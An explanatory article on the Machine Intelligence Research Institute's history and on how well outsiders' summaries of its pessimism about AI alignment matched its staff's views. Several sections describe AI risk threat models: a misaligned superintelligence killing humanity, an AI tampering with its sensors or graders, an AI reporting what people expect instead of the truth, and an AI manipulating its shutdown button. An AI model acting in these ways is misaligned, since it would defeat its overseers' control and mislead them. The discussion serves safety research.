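# External summaries of MIRI's worldview and whether MIRI researchers endorsed them

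## What MIRI argued and who restated it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at everything. It differs from other groups with the same worry in two ways. Its researchers expect that, on the present course, attempts to align such an AI (to make it reliably pursue what its makers intend) will fail. And for much of the 2010s, they worked on abstract mathematics about reasoning and choice, whose relevance to the danger was hard for outsiders to see. Several outsiders have since tried to explain the reasons for the pessimism and the mathematics. MIRI's staff accepted some of these explanations, corrected or rejected others, and sometimes did not respond.

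Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), Yudkowsky looked into this, decided he had been completely wrong, and turned the institute towards alignment around 2003. Between 2006 and 2012 he wrote a long series of blog posts that led to the forum LessWrong, where much of the later argument about MIRI took place. In 2013, under Luke Muehlhauser, the institute renamed itself MIRI and turned to mathematical research. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Muehlhauser as executive director from 2011 to 2015. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, succeeded him.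 In 2017 MIRI began a second, engineering-heavy line of research, which Soares wrote in December 2020 had "largely failed".

MIRI now works mostly on public communication and policy change, which its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named as its new top priority. Malo Bourgon has become chief executive and Soares president. By the end of 2025, MIRI had a communications team of roughly seven people, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a governance team that was drafting an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, and it still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Two gifts in early 2026, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, helped roughly triple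 MIRI's reserves, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). It has since started a news and analysis channel, AI StopWatch, and published policy memos. MIRI's own history says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", and Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

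A summary of MIRI's worldview written in 2017 described an active research programme, while one written in 2023 explained why people who had once hoped to solve the problem themselves no longer expected anyone to solve it in time.

### The expectation that alignment will fail

MIRI's current statement of its case is *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay by six people, including Soares and Yudkowsky. It first argues that AI will not stall at human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to an AI is far easier than enlarging a brain. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The essay then argues that a superintelligence would very likely behave as though it had goals, that these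 would very likely be the wrong ones, and that a system so much more capable than people, with the wrong goals, would kill them. According to the essay, a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this.

Bensinger and colleagues predict extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding and methods, a condition that paraphrases can easily omit. They do not think alignment is impossible. Bourgon goes further and writes that MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

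### The foundational research

Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent that, like any real machine, is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. Suppose a robot that sorts screws on a workbench has a screwdriver for a hand, and its own memory board is behind a panel within reach. In textbook decision theory, the robot calculates the payoff f(a) of each available action a and takes the action with the highest payoff. This assumes the robot is outside the workbench, sending in actions and getting back results. But one available action is to open the panel and alter the board. A different robot would then choose the actions, perhaps with a different idea of what counts as a sorted screw.

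Demski and Garrabrant, both at MIRI, draw the contrast in *Embedded Agency* (2019) with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed screen or controller, is too small to store a full model of her world, can modify her own mind, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. There is a good theory for Alexei's case. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent, considers every environment that a computer program could produce, weights each program of length ℓ by 2^(−ℓ) so that simpler worlds count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, though, and unlike Emmy, it is always bigger than the worlds it reasons about.

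Suppose Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take action A. The probability of A is then zero, and when she asks how likely a good result B would be if she took A, the standard formula P(B and A)/P(A) gives 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant show that reasoning by proof instead can be worse. In their example, an agent that wants only money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for a proof that one choice pays more than the other, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof in favour of the $5. If it could prove the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0", it would take the $5. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the sentence would make it true, and the agent can prove this in advance. By Löb's theorem, whenever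 one can prove "if P is provable, then P", one can prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of the sentence, given enough time to search, and takes the $5.

Logical uncertainty is a related gap. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). The answer follows from the definition of pi, so no observation of the world bears on it, but someone who has not done the computation should presumably put the chance at one half. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no physical reasoner can. In 2016 MIRI researchers published an algorithm that learns sensible probabilities for such claims. For digits too far out to predict, it eventually gives each claim of the form "this digit is a 7" a probability of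 about 10 percent.

None of this is a component that an engineer could install in a chatbot, and Demski and Garrabrant do not offer it as one. They write that they feel they understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy as well. Outsiders kept asking why such understanding should make an AI safer, when companies train their systems and do not design them from principles. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, offered an answer in 2017. She wrote that researchers who never resolve their confusions about intelligence end up hiding them in boxes. If they train a neural network to predict mathematical facts, for example, the puzzle of logical uncertainty is hidden in whatever the network learned, and nobody understands it any better than before. If designers had an idealised algorithm for good reasoning and built a system that approximated it, they would have an account of why the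 system acts as it does. Without one, Taylor thought, any belief that the system is aligned deserves suspicion.

Taylor also presented the opposing considerations that good reasoning may be as messy and hard to formalise as biology, and that the success of deep learning suggests AI systems do best when they learn their rules of thought from data. She found both sets of intuitions at least somewhat compelling.

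### The 2013 strategy conversation

Outsiders wanted MIRI to explain itself before any of the written summaries existed. On 27 October 2013, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, opens with Karnofsky admitting that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often agreed among themselves that MIRI's strategy was bad. He added, "But I don't really know what you guys are doing or why."

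Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, answered that civilisation was not handling the problem and he did not expect it to start, so MIRI should assemble people who could map the theoretical problems and then solve them. Muehlhauser, its director, shared that reason but said he had others too. He expected some strategic insights to come only from doing the technical work. He also thought that such work attracted abler people than strategy research did and got more traction with academics. The two men backed the same programme for partly different reasons, so a summary that was accurate for one would have been somewhat inaccurate for the other.

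Much of the argument that followed concerned why an AI would end up with the wrong goals when its beliefs were right. Yudkowsky answered that reality "bites back" against wrong beliefs but not against wrong goals. An AI that thinks things fall upwards will make bad predictions, which its healthy parts can notice, but a slightly wrong goal produces no such signal. He imagined a system that reliably makes people happy but can do so only by making them smile. If it gained the power to produce smiles directly, it would cover everything in smiley faces. Yudkowsky said the system would have understood the difference between smiles and happiness all along. The programmers would have misread its goal, and they would have learned nothing from ten thousand good results about how it would behave under new conditions.

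Steinhardt and Amodei thought this AI design was very strange. They objected that the world changes all the time, so a system this brittle would break down long before it became powerful enough to be dangerous. They concluded that there should be some link between whether an AI is safe and whether it works at all. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI can work without being safe. The exchange clarified where the two sides disagreed, which Karnofsky had not known at the start. Both expected a powerful AI to model the world well, but they disagreed about how reassuring that was.

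The visitors also repeatedly restated Yudkowsky's position to him, and he did not always agree with their versions. Steinhardt suggested that Yudkowsky thought an AI might well form a concept resembling human fulfilment, but one that also included things people do not want, such as direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. Yudkowsky said yes. Amodei asked whether it was fair to say, more broadly, that Steinhardt wanted statistical evidence of safety while Yudkowsky wanted formal proof. Yudkowsky rejected this description. He thought existing formal logic was a bad fit for the outside world, and hoped for proofs about the AI's own reasoning, especially the part that rewrites itself, while the AI used probabilities to reason about the world.

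Then Steinhardt tried to summarize Yudkowsky's view of goals in AI. In his summary, a system with goals both internally and in its outward behaviour is dangerous, one with goals only internally is incoherent, and one with no goals is safe but too slow. Yudkowsky changed the last part to "Safe but hard to make." Amodei said this was new to him, because he had thought Yudkowsky considered a system without goals unsafe or incoherent. Steinhardt added that he was translating Yudkowsky's view and not necessarily agreeing with it.

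One conversation is too little to generalise from. Still, the narrow restatement needed no correction, while the two broad ones did. Those corrections took seconds because Yudkowsky was in the room, whereas someone who writes a summary has to post it and wait for a response.

### Who speaks for MIRI, and what counts as endorsement

Because Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had different reasons, it is unclear whose beliefs a summary of "MIRI" should capture. Taylor put the name in quotation marks in her 2017 post for this reason, writing that MIRI consists of people with differing views. She used "MIRI view" to mean some combination of the views of Yudkowsky, Soares and the mathematician Benya Fallenstein. She thought their views were similar enough to treat together and were what most people meant by MIRI's position.

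That convention is sensible, but it leaves out many people. Bourgon describes the staff as sharing only "a loose set of intuitions" about the challenge, and says that MIRI should drop any old "stereotypical" belief that turns out to be wrong. His strategy update includes a dissent from a colleague who wanted research to remain central. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast was that human-level general AI would arrive in nine years, but one respondent forecast 52. When Soares approves a summary, he confirms that it matches his own views, which may differ from those of Yudkowsky or the researcher who forecast 52 years.

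Endorsement, in the strict sense, is a statement by someone on MIRI's staff at the time that a summary accurately describes their beliefs. Other reactions are weaker evidence. A researcher may sincerely call a summary a useful contribution because it started a discussion or set out a disagreement clearly, even while thinking half of it is wrong. A researcher may also correct particular phrases, as Yudkowsky did with Steinhardt's "too slow". That correction shows what he thought of those phrases but only weakly suggests that he found the rest acceptable, since people often correct what they notice first and then run out of time. A researcher who doesn't reply may agree with the summary or may just be too busy to respond.

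Taylor reported that she had checked her list of intuitions behind foundational research with Soares, and that he confirmed they were similar to some of his main ones. This endorsement, given to a colleague, is about as favorable as any in the early record, but it is still narrow. It leaves open what Soares would have added and how similar the intuitions were. Taylor also warned that she usually could not convey an intuition in text, and could at best write down what someone who had it would feel like saying and how one might acquire it.

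The ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in a post for Econlib (2011), is a stricter standard. To pass, a person has to state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. Caplan adapted Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation, so that believers try to tell an impostor from one of their own. He was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones, and he offered to settle it with bets. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians.

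The summaries of MIRI's reasons meet this standard only loosely. They were signed, so a MIRI researcher who approved one was judging a text rather than trying to detect an impostor. The chat-room version is also harder because the impostor must answer questions he did not choose, whereas someone writing a summary can keep to what he knows. One of Caplan's readers commented that a person can repeat an opponent's argument without understanding why the opponent holds it, a problem that no version of the test removes. This objection has some force here because Yudkowsky has doubted whether explanation alone can convey his reasons.

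The main attempts by outsiders, in order of date, are these:

- 2017: Daniel Dewey, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on the case for MIRI's foundational research.
- 2018: Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, on the same subject.
- 2020: Issa Rice, who divided the case for that research into several distinct ones.
- 2021: Ngo again, with summaries of Yudkowsky's pessimism that Yudkowsky corrected.
- 2022: Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky.
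- 2023: Karnofsky, ten years after the strategy conversation, with a summary of Soares's view that he revised with Soares.
- 2023 to 2026: several readings of MIRI that its staff rejected.

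## Opposing views on whether outsiders can state MIRI's reasons

Anyone who summarises MIRI's reasons assumes that an outsider can learn them by reading and asking questions. Christiano has argued that most of Yudkowsky's points were in circulation before he listed them, some in a more careful form. If so, the reasons are codified knowledge, which people can pass on in writing. Yudkowsky has argued that people can read and repeat his explanations and still miss what he is trying to show them, which would mean that a good part of the reasons is tacit knowledge and takes practice or personal contact to acquire.

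### Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin"

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives 43 points on why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that he had failed several times to organise the material and was posting a list of "individual rants" instead. In point 41 he took it as a bad sign for the field that nobody else had written such a list first.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, disagreed that same month. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that Yudkowsky's list was mostly rhetoric or teaching. In his view, it collected points that people had made before, and Yudkowsky's choice of which ones were important reflected his own unusual interests. Christiano thought other people were making more careful arguments about more important difficulties,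 and gave ARC's work as the example. By his count, ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. He said that about half of the ten were also in the list, and that the rest were, if anything, more important because they bore on alignment methods that someone might really use.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting an AI to report what it knows. ARC imagines an AI that predicts the future and can show people a scene that looks fine when something has gone badly wrong out of view. The researchers then play a game where a "builder" proposes a way to train the AI to be honest about what it knows, and a "breaker" looks for a case where that training would fail.

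One of Christiano's ten difficulties is that if designers define an AI's goal in terms of sensor readings, the AI can reach it by tampering with the sensors. Similarly, Yudkowsky says in point 19 that he knows of no way to use rewards or sensory input to make an AI care about particular things in the world. Another, subtler difficulty on Christiano's list can arise even if the people grading the AI's answers in training never make a mistake. An AI that understands the world already contains a model of how people judge, so it can score perfectly by predicting what a person would say instead of reporting what is true. The two methods give the same answers until the AI meets a case that people would get wrong, where predicting their answer repeats their error.

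At least one of the ten seems to have no counterpart in Yudkowsky's list. Trainers might reward quick answers, hoping that an honest policy is the fastest to run. But if the AI works by searching for a policy, it may spend most of its time on the search, and slow policies may be faster to find. Rewarding speed would then favour the slow policies that the trainers wanted to rule out.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had skimmed the ARC report and found no central list of difficulties. He thought people should say what problems they are trying to solve and collect them in one place, and admitted he had not done enough of this himself. Christiano pointed him to a long footnote to the post listing the ten difficulties, which he had written off the top of his head. Christiano said the report states one problem at the start and then goes through possible solutions and what is wrong with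 each. He doubted that a bulleted list would have been clearer.

That reply was about layout. Yudkowsky did not dispute that ARC's difficulties were of the same kind as his, or name any that ARC had missed. He had a valid but smaller point, since readers have to pull ARC's difficulties out of a long argument about training methods, and Christiano made his list only after Yudkowsky had published one.

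The overlap is decent evidence that people outside MIRI can independently find many of the same technical problems, but much weaker evidence that they can explain why MIRI is so pessimistic. Christiano estimated the risk of losing control to AI as closer to 20% than 99.99%. He and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the obstacles but disagreed widely about the odds, so Yudkowsky's certainty must come from something other than the obstacles they agree on.

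Christiano thought that most of the arguments behind Yudkowsky's position had never appeared in public in a form that others could check. He thought that people who found the position important should try to understand the arguments well enough to write them up. He treated this as a job that nobody had done yet, and gave no sign of thinking it impossible.

### Retellings by lsusr and Taylor

A month after "AGI Ruin" came out, a blogger who writes as lsusr retold Yudkowsky's list in his own words in *The Alignment Problem* (2022). He left out his own opinions, except to say that he was much more optimistic.

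According to the retelling, which is short and easy to follow, humanity will build general AI as fast as it can, because a general system is more powerful than the narrow ones it could replace. Countries will not agree to stop, since they mostly failed to agree about nuclear weapons, even though those are expensive, need rare materials and are hard to make in secret. The first general AI will kill everyone by default. Alignment is a security problem in which the attacker is far smarter than the defender, and nobody can test the defence without facing the attacker.

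Readers thought parts of this were inaccurate. lsusr had written that a superhuman AI will by default hack its reward function, by tampering with its sensors or with the people who score it. One reader doubted that this was central to Yudkowsky's view. This reader wrote that designers can already build systems whose goals concern a model of the world, and that such a system will not tamper with its goal. But its model does not divide the world as people do, so the designers cannot make the thing they want its goal. Another reader objected to the security framing, arguing that Yudkowsky would probably say nobody can defend against a superintelligence and still get useful work out of it, so the task is to build one that isn't an adversary.

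Both readers were guessing at what Yudkowsky would say, and nobody in the comments accepted or rejected the retelling on MIRI's behalf. The original list partly supports their guesses. lsusr wrote that an AI given a narrow problem will sacrifice humanity to solve it, "Because that's what you told it to do." Yudkowsky mocks the idea that training works like making a wish to a genie. He argues that builders have no reliable way to make an AI pursue their instructions at all, while lsusr describes an AI that follows them too literally.

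lsusr also left out the pivotal act, which is Yudkowsky's term for an action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky relies on it to answer people who want to build only weak or limited AI. Their restraint achieves nothing, he says, if Facebook's AI lab destroys the world six months later. lsusr's answer to the same people is that everyone will want the more powerful system. That's a reasonable argument, but it is a different one. He got Yudkowsky's conclusions right and swapped out several of the reasons, and a reader who knew only the retelling would have no way to tell.

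Jessica Taylor, who had left MIRI by then, posted her own model of why alignment might be hard in 2023. She got it mainly from Yudkowsky and, to a lesser extent, from Christiano. She thought she would be pretty good at passing an ideological Turing test for Yudkowsky on this subject, though not on how soon general AI will arrive. In the post, she wanted a position close enough to his that they could discuss the subject in the same terms, and was not attempting to pass such a test.

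Much of her case rests on consequentialism, which Yudkowsky uses to mean thinking aimed at finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome, not the ethical theory. Some problems plainly require it, such as fixing a sink, where a solution is good if the sink ends up working. Taylor argued that mathematics requires it too. A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is valid or invalid whatever its effects on the world, but a mathematician looking for one has to work out which lines of thought are likely to lead to a proof, which is a kind of planning. Taylor expected AI systems to need consequentialism too once the problems became hard enough.

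She also disagreed with Yudkowsky on some points. She didn't accept his thesis that human value is fragile, because she thought people's values probably contain redundancy, like a trained neural network that keeps working after losing some of its neurons. And she was not very worried about the machine learning of the time, which mostly trained systems on short-term goals such as predicting the next word.

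Taylor's post is good evidence that someone can put a large part of Yudkowsky's reasoning into plain prose. It is poor evidence that an outsider can, because she had worked at MIRI and may have learned in conversation what she later wrote down. Her confidence about the ideological Turing test is also only her own estimate.

MIRI's own staff also write short summaries. Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives ten points, because he found "AGI Ruin" fairly long and too focused on specific technical problems. His first point is that an AI capable of science and engineering will probably far outperform people as soon as someone builds it, or very soon after. He bases this on the power of general intelligence, meaning whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though evolution never selected them for it. Bensinger evidently thought ten points could convey the main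 reasons, so brevity alone can't be the problem with outsiders' summaries. But he already understood the material he was condensing, which his readers may not.

### Homework exercises and perpetual motion

Yudkowsky made his case at length in September 2021, when he and Ngo argued about alignment on Discord, with Soares moderating. Ngo thought that an AI could become very good at mathematics or science without acquiring goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky thought that proving theorems, chipping stone axes and manipulating people use the same patterns of thought, and that an AI that learned to do one of these in a general enough way would be close to doing the others. Ngo asked him what these tasks have in common. Yudkowsky replied that he had tried to explain this to others without much success.

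Yudkowsky compared the difficulty to the physicist Richard Feynman's story about students at a Brazilian university. They had learned that light reflected from "a medium with an index" is polarised, but had not realised that this applied to sunlight reflected off water. Yudkowsky worried that people could similarly learn a definition of consequentialism and then fail to recognise consequentialism when they saw it.

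Yudkowsky said that people need homework exercises to learn to see consequentialism, but that he had not figured out which ones to set. He compared this to learning that the order of addition never matters. Some children realise it as soon as they see that 1 + 2 equals 2 + 1, while others need to count apples and then banknotes. He remembered being young enough to add 3 to 5 by counting "5, 6, 7", and to suspect that a sufficiently clever person could make the answer 7. He also believed he had a particular talent for this kind of mathematics, so other people would need more exercises than he had needed.

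Thinking about human intelligence and evolution had not been enough for even Yudkowsky to grasp the general idea. It clicked only when he was writing a story, never published, about time travel in a universe that had to be consistent. For the time loop to close, events had to lead the traveller to do whatever sent him back. In the story, this killed the people who built the time machine, who would otherwise have stopped the trip. A process with no mind had produced an outcome as dangerous as any that a planner could have chosen. Yudkowsky later told people to picture an AI that maximises paperclips as a faulty time machine that outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to more paperclips, but he didn't think this explanation had worked either.

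Yudkowsky compared arguing with people about AI designs to arguing with inventors of perpetual motion machines. When someone finds the flaw in a machine, the inventor comes back with a more complicated one, until the design is so intricate that the inventor can no longer follow the refutation. Yudkowsky said that once he had talked people out of one AI design, they invented a slightly different one and told him the new one wasn't consequentialist.

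His example was the problem of building an AI that lets its operators press a shutdown button but has no incentive to make them press it. He could imagine showing someone why one attempt after another fails, until they saw the pattern. But the exercise requires working with expected utility, the sum of an agent's scores for each outcome weighted by how likely it is. He predicted that they would then propose an AI that does not use explicit expected utilities and think they had avoided the problem.

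He also cited his earlier long series of blog posts, which was supposed to convey principles, such as a connection between thermodynamics and how evidence should change beliefs. He said many readers instead took away "a vague spirit of how to reason and argue", because post after post had exposed them to that.

Yudkowsky combined two complaints here. People who need homework have not understood him, but the inventor of perpetual motion machines may have understood the second law of thermodynamics and not been persuaded by it. The law fits in a sentence, and someone can recite it accurately while sketching a machine that breaks it. Similarly, an outsider writing a summary only has to state MIRI's reasons, which is much less than Yudkowsky wanted from Ngo.

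The comparison also depends on the point in dispute. Physicists can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without studying its design because they have extensive experimental evidence for the laws it would break. Nobody has comparable evidence that every AI good enough at planning is dangerous regardless of its design. Someone who responds with a new design might have misunderstood the argument, or might have a fair objection.

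Yudkowsky said that people who had not done the homework could at least recognise that they did not know what different abilities have in common, and that this ignorance would make the abilities look more separate than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, since people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Given that concession, it is hard to see why ignorance alone should move an outsider towards MIRI's view.

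### Ngo's guesses at Yudkowsky's answers

Twice in these conversations, Yudkowsky asked Ngo to predict what Yudkowsky was about to say. Ngo could not choose the questions, just as the person being tested cannot in Caplan's chat-room test.

On 5 September Yudkowsky asked Ngo to guess why he, Yudkowsky, would think it more dangerous to have an AI solve scientific problems than prove theorems. Ngo guessed that people have to read and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky said that was one factor. Ngo then suggested that science takes a lot of knowledge of the real world. Yudkowsky accepted this too, though he would have put it in terms of making up hypotheses about the world. He then added a third factor that Ngo had not mentioned, consequentialism. A scientist has to design experiments, which means searching for a set-up that will have particular consequences.

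Three days later, Ngo asked why a planning system could not be non-consequentialist about which plans it produces, just as the brain's visual cortex recognises objects without apparently pursuing anything. Yudkowsky said this felt like another case of the students and the water, and asked Ngo to guess his reply. Ngo guessed that a system trained by people rating its plans may learn to write plans that get high ratings instead of good plans. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was asking for "nonwet water". He said the problem would remain even if training went exactly as intended, because a plan is a path to some outcome, so producing one is consequentialist whatever system does it.

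This is probably the best evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Ngo was able and patient, had offered to stop debating and simply learn, and had spent hours hearing Yudkowsky explain the idea. He still guessed wrong about the part Yudkowsky had said was hard to teach.

Ngo then described a system that makes plans only for imaginary situations. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea made sense and that such a system might be somewhat safer. He then set an exercise in which the same planner, with nothing inside it changed, is given the actual world as its hypothetical. The planner is now dangerous, so the danger was already in the planning rather than in whether the system cared about reality. Ngo said he thought they were getting closer to the same page. Less than an hour after the wrong guess, Yudkowsky had come up with a homework exercise that seemed to help and is short enough to include in a summary.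 A reader of the dialogue suggested other exercises, such as studying physics and economics and looking for places to apply the ideas that are unlike any the student has seen before.

Ngo also asked for a summary of his own position, and Yudkowsky was not sure he could give one that wasn't a straw man. He couldn't see why Ngo thought theorem-proving would tell them much about using AI to solve alignment. If each man struggled to state the other's reasons, part of the trouble may have been how far apart their views were, rather than anything peculiar to MIRI's ideas.

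Outsiders may also lack some of the reasons because Yudkowsky chose not to share them. He told Ngo that he was reluctant to speculate in print about how to build general AI, and that anyone really clever would keep quiet about it too. In a later conversation, Ngo asked how they should proceed, given that Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to explain directly his model of what separates humans from chimpanzees. The following year, Ngo wrote that if Yudkowsky's confidence depends on ideas he won't publish, it is up to him to make that clear so that others can take it into account.

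### Reading the list and writing it

In point 41 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote that reading the document cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher. He said many people can read it and agree with it, but his peers would be those who could have written it from scratch, unprompted. He was sure that some of his analysis was mistaken, and he thought that finding and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. In point 39, he said that the ability to notice lethal difficulties was opaque to him, and that he did not know how to train people to notice them without his arguing them into it.

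The distinction is sound, since a student can check every line of a proof and agree with it without having been able to discover it. But it concerns who can do original research, and an outsider who is far from able to do that can still report Yudkowsky's views accurately. Point 41 does imply that an accurate summary doesn't prove its writer could apply MIRI's reasoning to a case MIRI has not discussed.

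Yudkowsky also inferred from other people's silence that they couldn't write such a list. The one innocent explanation he considered was that someone might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up clearly, and he wasn't hopeful about that. Christiano's answer suggests a better explanation. If other researchers thought such a list mostly reflected Yudkowsky's interests, they had little reason to spend time writing it, even if they could.

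Commenters on Christiano's post offered further explanations for people's silence. One reader had privately written a list of disagreements with "AGI Ruin" that matched much of Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why it had stayed private, and worried that people were holding back for fear of how others would react. Some readers blamed his condescension. Another thought people mostly keep quiet for ordinary reasons, such as feeling that they are still learning. The private list contained objections, so it doesn't show that its writer could have produced "AGI Ruin", but it does show that a person's silence in this field is weak evidence that they have nothing to say.

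### Intuitions that outrun explanation

Ngo drew a harsher conclusion from his days with Yudkowsky. In a June 2022 comment on Christiano's post, he wrote that if Yudkowsky understood his own ideas well enough to justify his confidence, Yudkowsky would have found them easier to explain and would have had much more to say about the details of consequentialism and human evolution.

Zack Davis, a longtime LessWrong writer, asked why Ngo was so confident that an expert's correct intuitions can't go beyond what the expert can explain. Davis granted that people who don't trust the expert are entitled to ask for an explanation. But he argued that the expert's own confidence should depend on whether he is right, not on how easily he can convince people.

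Ngo replied that this was a judgement call and gave his reasons. He said it should be easier to explain something to other experts than to the public, and easier to explain it to those experts than to persuade them that it is true. He added that an expert's intuition is more likely to be correct if the expert has a clear sense of what evidence would strengthen it. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was not doing particularly well by any of these standards. In their debate, Ngo had pressed Yudkowsky for predictions rather than accounts of past events, and Yudkowsky had seemed confused that Ngo cared about this.

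Christiano took a position between them. He agreed with Davis that someone can reach high confidence through intuition without being able to explain it, but thought that successful predictions are usually needed to show that the intuition is reliable. He argued that if Yudkowsky's intuitions come from observing the world, Yudkowsky should be able to make forecasts that others can check within a few years, and should worry more about hindsight bias if he can't. If they come from testing ideas against careful argument, Yudkowsky need not be able to write down a convincing argument, but he should be right more often than his opponents when both sides examine the details. In the post itself, Christiano had compared this to mathematicians, who develop intuitions about which theorems are true but settle disagreements by the normal rules of proof.

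Davis's defence seems right, but it offers little help to anyone writing a summary. If Yudkowsky's intuitions go beyond what he has explained, outsiders still have only his explanations to work from. Christiano's test has a similar limit, because good forecasts would show that Yudkowsky's intuitions deserve trust but not what they are. Ngo's distinction between explaining and persuading is the most useful part of the exchange for judging summaries. A person can reject a view and still describe it correctly, so a summariser's disagreement with MIRI is not evidence of misunderstanding.

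Soares argued that an AI's abilities may suddenly start to work far beyond the situations it trained on, while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Christiano replied that this was too vague to be helpful, and asked what the AI would be thinking at that point. He suspected that he understood Soares and Yudkowsky's position better than almost anyone else outside MIRI, but he still could not find the argument. He wrote that MIRI did its thinking in private and that other people saw only the vague intuitions that resulted.

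Another commenter objected that making a problem concrete may itself be the hard part, in which case Christiano's method would fail where it mattered. Christiano answered that he wanted only examples of the difficulty and of how it would defeat particular approaches, nothing formal. The exchange is some evidence against the view that the reasons are already public. Christiano had said that Yudkowsky mostly collected familiar points, yet he reported that he could not find the reasoning behind one of MIRI's major claims.

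### What each view predicts

If MIRI's reasons are ordinary arguments with some steps missing, as Christiano's post suggests, an outsider who reads closely and asks questions should be able to write a summary that MIRI staff accept. Staff should have specific corrections, fewer with each draft, and should be able to supply missing arguments when asked. Outsiders working separately should arrive at much the same reasons, though perhaps in a different order. Differences of emphasis would mean little, because Yudkowsky asked readers in 2021 not to name a "main idea", saying that what he argues depends on what the other person doubts.

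If Yudkowsky is right, the corrections should continue, and many should concern consequentialism. Outsiders would report his conclusions accurately but, like lsusr, give reasons other than his. The better summaries should come from people who have long talked or worked with MIRI researchers. If he is withholding some of his reasons, every summary should have the same gaps, and MIRI staff would decline to fill them.

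Approval by MIRI staff would therefore support Christiano's view more than it would weaken Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky never denied that people can follow his list and agree with it. If a summariser correctly predicted his answer to a new question, that would be stronger evidence against his view, but Ngo managed this only in part.

Yudkowsky's complaints in 2021 were about explaining why AI is dangerous, not the case for MIRI's foundational research. Someone could fail all of his homework and still accurately explain why MIRI studied logical uncertainty. If he is right, outsiders should find it easier to explain the reasons for MIRI's research than the reasons for its pessimism, whereas Christiano's view gives no particular reason to expect a difference. Taylor warned in 2017 that she usually could not convey an intuition in text, which is a reason to expect some trouble explaining the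 research too.

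## Dewey and Ngo on why MIRI did foundational research, 2017 to 2018

Daniel Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety and had been talking with MIRI researchers for about five years. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI a grant in 2016 while stating strong reservations about its research. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (July 2017), Dewey first tried to explain why MIRI did this work, then explained his own reservations about it.

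MIRI called its foundational research "highly reliable agent design." Dewey took it to mean describing reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way, leaving efficiency aside. His list of topics included logical uncertainty, a theory of choice for an agent that others can copy or predict, and a way for an agent to reason reliably about a similar agent with far more computing power.

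### Dewey's basic case

Dewey understood MIRI, "or at least Nate and Eliezer", to believe that advanced AI would very probably cause catastrophic harm unless researchers made significant progress on many of these problems. He added that they allowed some chance that another approach would make the research unnecessary, but knew of no such approach. He had often asked why they believed this and come away without crisp reasons. The version he found most compelling, and most consistent with what he had heard, has three premises, in wording he credited to himself and Karnofsky:

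1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once these become capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make lots of mistakes.
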